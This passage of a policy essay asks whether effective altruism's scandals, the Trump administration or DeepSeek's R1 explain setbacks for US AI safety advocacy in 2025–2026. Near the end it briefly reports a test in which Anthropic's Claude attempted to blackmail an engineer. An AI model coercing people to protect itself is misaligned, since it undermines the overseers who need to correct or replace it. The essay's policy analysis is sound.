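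Alstott was discreet too. In April 2023 he emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet." RAND said this was because the proposal was not final. Such discretion can protect an advocate from attack for a while, but when it comes out, it supports the accusation that EA works in secret. The former congressman David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that Horizon's funding arrangement looked like an attempt to mask its ties, an objection that did not depend on FTX's fraud.

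Fundraisers for EA organizations said in mid-2023 that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few others were giving more to make up for the loss of FTX, and most had changed little. The caution was an effect of damaged reputation, but that effect seems to have been small compared with the loss of FTX's own donations.

Encode is a better example of silence, though it does not involve EA. Calvin said nothing publicly about the subpoenas for two months because he did not want to distract from SB 53.

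### What people know and think of EA

The general public can't have held EA's scandals against AI safety unless it had heard of EA, and very few people have. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for its Pulse project. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy," a term the researchers had made up. When asked to explain what effective altruism meant, only 1–2% showed even a loose understanding.

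The scandals do not seem to have made EA much better known. Rethink Priorities got nearly the same estimates in the first round of the survey, when it questioned 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024. *Pulse 2024* concluded that awareness of EA had not reliably increased since FTX collapsed. Far more people had heard of FTX (16% in 2025) and Bankman-Fried (20%) than of EA, and both figures were falling.

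Of those who did know EA, 65–70% had a positive opinion and 20–28% a negative one. People who had also heard of FTX rated EA about a point lower on average, at 4.4 compared with 5.6 among those with the best understanding of the movement. This is the most direct measurement of reputational damage, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. But it probably rests on the answers of at most about a hundred people, since so few of the 5,600 knew what EA was. Those who remember FTX may also follow business news more closely and have read other criticism of EA.

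The damage was easier to see inside the movement. In December 2022 the same researchers asked effective altruists how they felt about EA before and after FTX collapsed. Satisfaction had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5, and more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures. By contrast, when researchers interviewed university students that winter, only 13 of the 233 who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The interviewers asked what EA meant and where the students had come across it, so they could have missed students who thought less of EA because of FTX but didn't mention it.

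Because 98% of voters could not describe EA, a politician would have gained few votes in 2025 by attacking it. If EA's reputation mattered, it mattered among people who work in politics and technology. They may know more about EA than most voters do, since Pulse found higher awareness among men, people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates of top universities, and many congressional aides and technology investors fit that description. But Pulse did not survey these aides and investors as a group, and people who know the movement well enough to work with it might judge it very differently from other educated Americans.

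The survey also found a difference between the parties that EA's scandals can't easily explain. Among respondents who had not heard of EA, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans felt positive about it after reading a short, neutral description that mentioned AI as one of its concerns. Support had slipped slightly since the summer of 2024, with the largest drop among Republicans. Because these respondents were judging the idea of EA rather than its history, an official's party may predict hostility to EA even where FTX has had no influence.

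Pulse measured opinions of EA itself, so it doesn't show whether a good proposal loses support when an effective altruist makes it. An experiment with policy staff would be a better test of the reputational explanation. Researchers could give staff identical memos on AI, attribute some to an EA-funded think tank and the rest to one with no connection to EA, and compare how much the staff trusted the advice.

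### Was EA a pretext?

The main objection to the reputational explanation is that officials who attacked EA already opposed AI regulation and merely found the movement a convenient target. Sacks fits this description well. Roytburg writes that Sacks had long wanted to leave AI and other technologies unregulated, and had defended this as the way to beat China. Neither of Sacks's attacks in 2025 shows when he came to dislike EA. A friendly or neutral remark from before November 2022, followed by a hostile one after FTX collapsed, would be good evidence that the scandal changed his mind about EA.

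The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had also taken sides before the OpenAI crisis was over. The day after Altman's removal, he posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism. Fortune (2023) read the post as confirming that he saw the crisis as a fight between accelerationists and doomers. The board's failure may have encouraged him, but he already supported a cause opposed to EA.

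The accusations also kept changing while the policy stayed the same, which is another reason to suspect a pretext. In July 2024, Cruz objected to Moskovitz paying officials' salaries. Late that year he asked the attorney general to investigate foreign influence, and singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had lobbied federal officials and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented this as Europeans trying to hamstring American AI. Sacks went from blaming one company's business strategy to blaming a group of billionaires within a month. These accusations could all be sincere, since people who dislike a movement tend to find several reasons for it. But the changes suggest that Cruz and Sacks would have criticized AI safety advocates even if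 EA had kept its good reputation.

Even if FTX had been honest and OpenAI's board had not fired Altman, opponents could still have complained about foreign influence, regulatory capture or Musk. The scandals therefore account only for the extra damage they allowed opponents to do. That damage might still be considerable, because "effective altruism" was a single name that connected donors, congressional fellows, think tanks and Anthropic, and after 2022 it also reminded people of a famous fraud.

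An insincere attack can also persuade people who hear it. Even if Sacks had made up his mind about regulation years before, his talk of Bankman-Fried could have made an undecided senator or White House aide more suspicious of AI safety advocates. To test this, we would need to know what those people thought before and after they heard him, which we can rarely learn from their public statements.

Some hostility to EA was not a pretext for deregulation. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted the government to do more about AI's present harms, and the NIST scientists were reportedly worried about their agency's integrity. But these critics mostly objected to EA's priorities, its methods or the source of its money, and they could have done so without the FTX or OpenAI board scandals. Sacks did use the FTX scandal, but he already opposed regulation. The reputational explanation would be much stronger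 if we could identify an official who had supported AI safety and then abandoned it because of either scandal, but none of these critics clearly fits that description.

### Two other stigmas

AI safety advocates had at least two other problems in 2025 that people could mistake for effects of EA's scandals. Many Republicans associated the word "safety" with Biden, and the advocates had supported SB 1047.

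Cruz's statement of July 2024 shows how easily the first of these mixes with hostility to EA. He complained about Moskovitz's fellows and about bureaucrats policing algorithms in the same passage, so a reader could come away disliking EA, Biden's AI policy or both. But the word "safety" did not put off every Republican. On May 23, 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, urged Commerce Secretary Lutnick to give the AI Safety Institute a larger role, saying the country needed to understand and predict China's progress in AI (House China Committee, 2025). Eleven days later, Lutnick renamed the institute and kept much of its work on national security. Even if EA played no part, both the request and the renaming would make sense if Republicans valued testing AI for dangers but some of them disliked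 what Biden had called it.

The record on SB 1047 could have hurt advocates because companies now knew what the advocates wanted and had fought them over it. The subpoenas OpenAI sent to Encode fit this explanation better than the reputational one. Encode had backed two AI bills and publicly opposed OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company, so OpenAI had reasons to treat it as an opponent regardless of effective altruism's reputation.

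Comparing how federal officials treated different organizations in 2025 could help separate these stigmas. CSET had received a great deal of EA money but had not sponsored SB 1047, while Economic Security California Action had sponsored the bill but came from the progressive left. If officials avoided CSET but still met the bill's supporters outside EA, the EA name would be a likely reason. If they avoided only the bill's sponsors, a likely reason would be the bill itself. Anthropic's treatment doesn't separate the stigmas, because the company had EA ties, had backed SB 1047 and talked about safety more than its competitors did. Sacks could have had any of the three in mind when he attacked it.

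## The change of administration

A new president can undo a predecessor's policies even if the reputation of the people who asked for them hasn't suffered. He can revoke executive orders on his own, and the officials he appoints to run agencies can rename programs, redirect them or cut their staff without a vote in Congress. Candidates often announce the biggest reversals in advance, which leaves a record of what they wanted and when.

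### From a campaign pledge to an executive order

Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he also said he would "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens," and accused the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, of using AI that way. The rally also came after the OpenAI board crisis, so the date alone can't rule out a connection to it. But the complaint about censorship had nothing to do with what went wrong at OpenAI or FTX.

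The pledge became party policy on July 8, 2024. In its platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform does not mention EA. It also promises to cut regulation, end the Democrats' "crackdown" on cryptocurrency and cancel what Republicans called the electric vehicle mandate, so AI was one item on a long list of Biden policies to reverse. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the AI pledge an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone, by executive order.

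Biden's order was easy to attack partly because it covered so much besides AI safety. According to Defense One (2024), it required developers of powerful models with both civilian and military uses to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. But the order had also led to guidance on how agencies use AI in decisions about government benefits, and to a rule applying anti-discrimination requirements to AI in health programs. A Republican who objected only to the parts about discrimination could get rid of them by cancelling the whole order, which would also end the requirement to share test results.

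Trump cancelled Biden's whole AI order on his first day. In the replacement he signed on January 23, he told officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order, and wrote that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas," Fortune (2025) reported. He didn't say which existing policies were holding AI back. The requirement to report test results ended with Biden's order. What happened to the agencies' other work depended on the review and on the people Trump appointed to carry it out.

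In a speech in Paris that February, Vance told American officials and foreign governments what the administration wanted, though the speech changed no rules. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and called for power plants and chip factories instead. In its review of Trump's first 100 days, Axios concluded that the focus on AI safety was "all but dead in D.C."

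That review also described deep cuts at NIST, particularly at its AI Safety Institute and its office for the semiconductor industry. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, made the cuts. DOGE also effectively shut down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the National Science Foundation halted and cut research grants. EA's reputation can't explain what happened at those agencies, so we have less reason to suspect that someone singled out AI safety than if DOGE had cut only the institute.

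### What the new administration kept

Trump's officials kept more of Biden's approach than Vance's speech suggested. The German Marshall Fund points to two White House budget office memos that require federal agencies to have human oversight and risk management for "high-impact AI," in language similar to some Biden-era policies. The United States also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name.

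The US institute's official mission changed in June from advancing "the science of AI safety" to evaluating and enhancing American innovation, but its work changed less. The Commerce Department said the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would look for vulnerabilities in US and foreign AI systems, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In July, the Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks.

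CAISI had completed more than 40 of those evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so its staff could see what the models could do. CAISI had renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made under Biden and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testing before release is one of the main things AI safety advocates had asked for, although the companies still took part voluntarily.

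The administration's choice of which AI safety work to keep is evidence against the reputational explanation. If officials had acted mainly out of hostility to EA, we would expect them to abandon work on catastrophic risks first, because EA had done so much to promote it. Instead they kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and turned against work on bias and fairness, which EA's critics on the left had accused the movement of neglecting. A Republican administration's dislike of Democratic social policy explains this much better than hostility to EA does. Keeping the tests doesn't show that officials thought well of EA, since the security agencies had their own reasons to want them.

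Trump's December order on state laws threatened AI safety advocates' gains more directly. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, on grounds such as interfering with interstate commerce or forcing companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument could apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which rely heavily on disclosure. The order exempted laws that protect children. It could not itself repeal any state law, and many legal experts expected court challenges to it because the Constitution lets only Congress preempt the states. According to the German Marshall Fund, observers still thought the order might discourage legislatures from passing new laws.

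### How often a new president changes policy

Whether these reversals need a special explanation depends partly on how often policy changes when the White House changes hands. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues were collecting data on lobbying for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) when George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton in 2001.

The researchers sampled lobbyists from official disclosure reports, giving the most active organizations a higher chance of selection, and asked each lobbyist which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicare payments for cervical cancer screening. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years. Choosing issues at random avoided the common mistake of studying only famous fights, in which something is more likely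 to have happened.

After four years, policy was the same on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. Lobbyists who wanted to keep an existing policy therefore had a large advantage over those who wanted a new one.

Of the 98 issues, 11 were over before the 2000 election. Bush's victory altered the course of 17 of the other 87. On seven of these, changes that Democrats had blocked moved ahead. On three, something Clinton had done was reversed, and on the other seven, the election put the issue on Washington's agenda or took it off. The effect depended heavily on how partisan the issue was.

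| Type of issue | Issues continuing past the election | Issues the election affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Somewhat partisan | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Nonpartisan | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| All | 87 | 17 | 20% |

One of the three reversals resembles the repeal of Biden's order. Late in Clinton's term, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed rules to reduce workplace injuries, which unions supported and business groups opposed. A business lobbyist told the researchers that a Bush administration would be less likely to go through with the rules, and he and his colleagues raised money for Bush. In 2001 the Republican Congress voted to repeal the rules, and Bush signed the repeal. The unions lost because the other party had won, which didn't depend on anyone discrediting the unions.

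The president's position mattered more than almost anything else the researchers measured. With other factors held at typical values, an existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. The 29% estimate is based on only 12 issues.

Baumgartner and colleagues also tested whether a reputation for power was associated with winning. They used the Power 25, *Fortune* magazine's former list of the lobbying organizations that Washington insiders considered most powerful. Having more of these organizations on a side had almost no correlation with that side winning (-0.03 after two years). This is only loosely relevant to EA, because a reputation for power is different from a reputation for honesty or good judgment. A scandal might do an organization great harm even if looking powerful does little to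 help it.

By the summer of 2024 Biden's order was clearly a partisan issue, so 43% is a better starting point than 20%. Even that is probably too low for an executive order that the new president had promised to repeal. The study may undercount issues that only agencies handled, and most of its issues involved Congress, where opponents have many chances to stop a change, whereas Trump could act alone. But the study covers one change of president, with only 21 strongly partisan issues, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 make it hard to say how much of what followed was due to the election. Its figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that Trump's repeal was ordinary.

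### Testing the explanation

The repeal of Biden's order seems to have depended far more on the election than on the scandals that hurt EA's reputation. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024 and EA's reputation had been just as bad, she would probably have kept the order, since she was Biden's vice president. If FTX had been an honest business and OpenAI's board had never fired Altman, Trump, once elected, would still have had a Democratic order to repeal and the same complaints about censorship and regulation.

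The change of president also explains how quickly and widely federal policy moved. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order along with dozens of others on his first day, and his appointees made the later changes at NIST and the Commerce Department. But the change of president doesn't explain what happened outside the federal executive branch. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 before the election, and Republican control was not enough to defeat AI safety, since Republican senators and governors helped defeat the moratorium on state laws.

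Technology companies may have begun adjusting to Trump before he won. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, written from an investor's point of view, argues that they hurried to present themselves as champions of American values as his return became more likely. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to military use, and Mark Zuckerberg later donated to Trump's inaugural fund. If companies were already adjusting in 2024, the scandals did not necessarily cause that year's cooling towards AI safety. But the article also gives other reasons for the cooling, including that some alarming predictions did not come true and that companies reacted against SB 1047.

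Policy also changed a great deal while Trump was in office, which is a problem for explanations that rely only on who is president. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an earlier proposal was inspired partly by Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had described as too dangerous to release publicly. Less than two weeks before signing, Trump had postponed a similar order because he feared it would weaken America's competitive advantage (Fortune, 2026).

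Trump's reasons for opposing Biden's rules had not changed. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he still took credit for removing the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them when the White House announced another order and an industry accord that September. Officials seem instead to have changed their minds about how dangerous the models were.

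EA's reputation probably doesn't explain the change, since administration officials were attacking the movement by name that same year. They could dislike EA and still adopt a version of a policy it had long supported. This weakens the claim that EA's bad reputation kept the White House from acting on AI safety in 2025, although officials might have acted sooner if they had trusted the people warning them.

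The 2026 turn towards safety was incomplete. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November, CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House had also gained more control over the center. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Testing continued under Trump, but the White House could expand or restrict it as it liked.

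### Was the administration partly a mediator?

The change of president may not be entirely separate from EA's reputation. If the scandals turned the technology investors around Trump against AI safety, the reputational damage would have had some of its effect through the change of president. The evidence that investors influenced Trump is stronger than the evidence that the scandals influenced the investors.

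The New York Review of Books described how Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, came to back Trump in 2024. By their own account they were the world's biggest cryptocurrency investors, and their firm held two AI funds worth billions. Trump's platform promised lighter rules for both industries, which would be reason enough to support him whatever they thought of EA.

Horowitz said that Trump had written the platform's passage on AI himself. If that is true, no adviser with a grudge against EA drafted it, although Trump may have been repeating what donors had told him. Horowitz also had an interest in presenting the candidate as someone who understood his industry. During the campaign, Trump's advisers reportedly drafted an order calling for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" on AI, much like the review he ordered in January. The administration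 therefore had the outline of its policy before Sacks took up his post.

Reputational damage could also have influenced the administration through Vance. Fortune (2024) reported that his views on AI came partly from his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit regulation. Some of them may have disliked EA, but they could have given Vance the usual arguments about innovation and competition without mentioning it.

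Musk is a harder case for the reputational explanation. *What next for artificial intelligence after the Trump-Musk blowup*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, credits his July 2024 endorsement of Trump and his money with bringing a group of technologists into government, including Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former Twitter executive who joined the White House policy staff. The article exaggerates the group's achievements by mid-2025, claiming they had already preempted state AI laws. But if it is right about the appointments, the donor who did most to bring these people in also endorsed SB 1047, about a month after endorsing Trump. EA's scandals had evidently not turned Musk against regulating AI. He may have valued Sacks and Krishnan for their business experience or loyalty, and cared less about their views on AI safety.

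Hostility to EA among Trump's later appointees can't have produced his promise to repeal Biden's order, because he made it about seven months before Musk endorsed him and nearly a year before he could appoint anyone. That hostility could have affected decisions made after the appointees took office, especially the December order on state laws, in which Trump told agencies to consult Sacks, though Sacks had long opposed regulating AI.

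The 2026 appointment of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director of CAISI is more suggestive. He was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). EA's reputation may have hurt him, since Anthropic had early ties to the movement. But Axios gave no reason for his departure, and the White House's quarrel with Anthropic over regulation could explain it equally well. His departure also came too late to have caused any of the 2025 setbacks.

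We would need evidence from inside the campaign or the transition to show that the administration was a mediator. This could be a donor's message to Trump's staff that cited FTX or the OpenAI board as a reason to reject AI safety, or an account of a candidate who was turned down for a post over ties to EA. Such pressure would have made little difference to the repeal of Biden's order, because Trump had already committed to it. It could have mattered more to the choice of Sacks, who also influenced decisions that Trump had not promised during the campaign.

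## DeepSeek and the race with China

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It rivaled OpenAI's recent models, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and anyone could download it. If R1 convinced American officials that China was about to overtake the United States, that fear could explain the setbacks that followed, whatever the officials thought of EA.

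### Why R1 surprised Washington

Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to hold back Chinese AI. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says R1 showed how quickly Chinese researchers could work around those limits. At about the same time, three other Chinese labs announced models that they said could match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Columbia Journalism Review wrote that American technology companies had not expected China to be a serious competitor.

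Fortune (2025) reported that Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. But Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, considered R1 a significant optimization of existing technology rather than a revolution, and said there were doubts about DeepSeek's figures. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, were also skeptical, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Warner asked whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek said, and Cornyn relayed a suggestion that China might be lying.

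### How a race becomes an argument against rules

People who see AI policy as a race with China treat any safety rule as a delay that helps China. A senator who holds this view can agree that a rule would prevent some harm and still vote against it. Ted Cruz made this argument when announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

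In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this reasoning works only if an American lead would last, rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. He disputes all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping rules would soon disappear. But someone who believes in the race could conclude the opposite from the same figures, since a country only a few months ahead can lose its lead through a short delay. R1 made the American lead look small, which made the argument against rules more persuasive.

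### Eight days in January

At first, few people outside the industry paid attention to R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to January 27, a week after the release. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store. Technology shares fell sharply that day, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025).

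| Date (January 2025) | Event | Planned before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 | – |
| 20 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order | Yes, promised since December 2023 |
| 21 | Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure | Almost certainly, given its size |
| 23 | Trump signs a new AI order that calls for an Action Plan within 180 days | Probably, since his advisers had reportedly drafted a similar order during the campaign |
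| 27 | Technology shares fall, and Trump calls R1 a "wake-up call" | No, both were reactions to R1 |

We can't separate the effects of R1, the inauguration and the new order by comparing policy before and after them, because every decision from February onwards came after all three. The dates can only rule out some effects. R1 can't have caused Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order, and it probably had little influence on the January 23 order, which he signed four days before the market fell. It could have influenced Vance's speech in Paris, the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute, the proposed moratorium on state laws and the December order.

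Officials' statements about R1 are better evidence than the dates. When a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" because AI would become cheaper, according to the Internet Governance Project. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO," which he claimed had "hamstrung American AI companies" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision that Trump had promised long before. Cruz likewise blamed DeepSeek's progress on Biden's AI policies.

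### Race framing before DeepSeek

Cruz was already warning in 2016 that the United States could endanger its security by ceding AI leadership to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Transformer dates the wider fear to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

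By the end of Biden's term, politicians in both parties commonly framed AI as a race with China. Axios reporters who spoke privately with his senior officials found that every conversation "came back to China." In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. R1 came out two months later, so American officials were thinking of AI as a race before DeepSeek's success.

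Opponents of SB 1047 also used the race with China as an argument. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." We don't know whether this argument influenced Newsom.

People close to AI safety also helped frame AI as a race with China. The export controls of October 2022 owed much to officials who had worked at CSET, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. CSET received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should work together to develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Transformer, which reports all this, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy (since renamed), so it had little reason to exaggerate the foundation's part.

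Matheny and Amodei wanted to slow China down without abandoning safety rules at home. But once officials accepted that the United States had to stay ahead, opponents of regulation could use that premise against SB 1047 and Biden's order. Some of the resistance that AI safety advocates met in 2025 may therefore have come from an argument their own allies had promoted, rather than from the FTX or OpenAI scandals.

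Researchers disagree about the extent to which China is racing the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), says "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Abiri finds a similar rivalry in the language of Chinese leaders and suggests this rivalry has led Beijing to soften some of its rules. American officials could have acted on their belief in a race even if that belief was wrong.

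### What Congress and the companies did with it

On April 8, 2025, a House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive." Witnesses warned members not to dismiss China's progress as imitation, and both parties agreed that the country had to respond, according to Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). The witnesses disagreed about export controls but stressed the need for steady investment in science, including reversing recent budget cuts. Congress could have increased that spending without weakening safety rules.

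R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes a larger change by comparing two Senate hearings. In May 2023, senators and witnesses on the Judiciary Committee discussed licensing AI developers and creating a new regulator, and Altman asked for regulation. In May 2025, the Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race," at which Altman said requiring approval before release would be "disastrous." The comparison exaggerates the effect of time, because different committees held the hearings and the Senate had passed from Democratic to Republican control. R Street also attributes the new attitude of Altman and other technology leaders partly to the new White House.

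A count of how often members mentioned China and safety in the same committee's hearings before and after R1 would be better evidence, but the available text studies measure other things. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) sorts testimony from six Senate hearings into themes, but all six took place in 2023 and 2024. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) codes each sentence of 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 for excessive trust in technology. Such language generally increased after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The sample is small and the study wasn't about China, but it suggests that executives' public language began to change two years before R1.

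The White House asked for comments on the Action Plan in February 2025 and received 10,068. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. It also argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic also wrote about maintaining American dominance, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Companies had good reason to write this way even without DeepSeek, because they were responding to an order whose stated goal was America's "global AI dominance."

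In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the submissions closely and used a language model to sort the full set by worldview. They found little advocacy for safety from industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. Their method can't show how much race framing contributed to this, because it partly assumes that talk of a race goes with opposition to rules. Their instructions to the model listed "compete with China" as a typical phrase of "accelerationists," people who favor speed and deregulation.

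For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from organizations' submissions. Of these, 605 concerned collecting evidence about AI's risks and 194 concerned export controls. Two months after R1's release, then, organizations were still asking for evidence about risks roughly three times as often as they raised export controls. The leading AI developers, however, tended to avoid the subject of risks.

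### Tests on the public

An experiment can show whether race framing changes people's minds. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the British nonprofit that Cruz later accused of foreign influence, ran one several years before R1. In the experiment, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, every participant read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers randomly chose some of them to read a short news article as well:

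- In one article, a National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning, but with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The article about staying ahead made little difference. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. But the control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of adding an argument for racing, not the effect of race framing itself. It also included no questions about safety rules for companies.

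Polls have asked more directly about the choice between safety and competition. In 2024, before R1, TIME reported that a large majority of American voters doubted the case for racing China without regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,299 registered voters surveyed two months after R1 still preferred stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully, while 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The questions differed, so these polls can't show a precise trend, but most voters evidently did not turn against safety rules because of DeepSeek.

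Describing AI as a race with China may still persuade some people. An undated poll by America's New Majority Project found that the threat of China leading in AI could "soften support" for restrictions on the technology, although people who wanted rapid development remained a minority.

### The race as a reason for safety measures

Competition with China also helped the case for export controls and for protecting advanced models from theft, which many AI safety advocates wanted. Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* said that R1 gave "ammunition" to people in the White House who favored export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who later urged Lutnick to give the AI Safety Institute a larger role, called for stronger controls within days.

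Even a hearing on China could turn to the dangers of AI itself. At one titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead," Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude attempted to blackmail an engineer, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to reassure him, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better.

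The administration cited the race with China to argue for fewer rules at home but did not consistently restrict China's access to chips. It later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained at a hearing in January 2026 that the administration was "ceding our advantages in the AI race," Roll Call reported. If fear of China had been the main reason for the administration's AI policy, we would expect tighter controls on the chips that Chinese developers need.

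Sacks thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, and that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China learning to make its own. His position was consistent, but Amodei also wanted America to win and drew the opposite conclusion about chips, so wanting to win the race doesn't determine chip policy by itself. Officials who trusted AI safety advocates might have been more likely to see R1 as a reason to test and guard models, so EA's reputation could have affected how officials responded. But Trump, Sacks and Cruz did not mention EA in their reactions to R1.

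### What DeepSeek added

DeepSeek did not start Washington's move away from safety rules, and there is little sign that it accelerated the shift. Mintz thought R1 might put pressure on the administration to finish its Action Plan early, but the White House published the plan 181 days after the January 23 order, almost exactly on the original deadline. R1's clearest effect was to give Sacks and Cruz, who already opposed regulation, an argument they could use immediately. It may have mattered more to undecided members of Congress, since a Chinese product at the top of the App Store was more convincing than a forecast.

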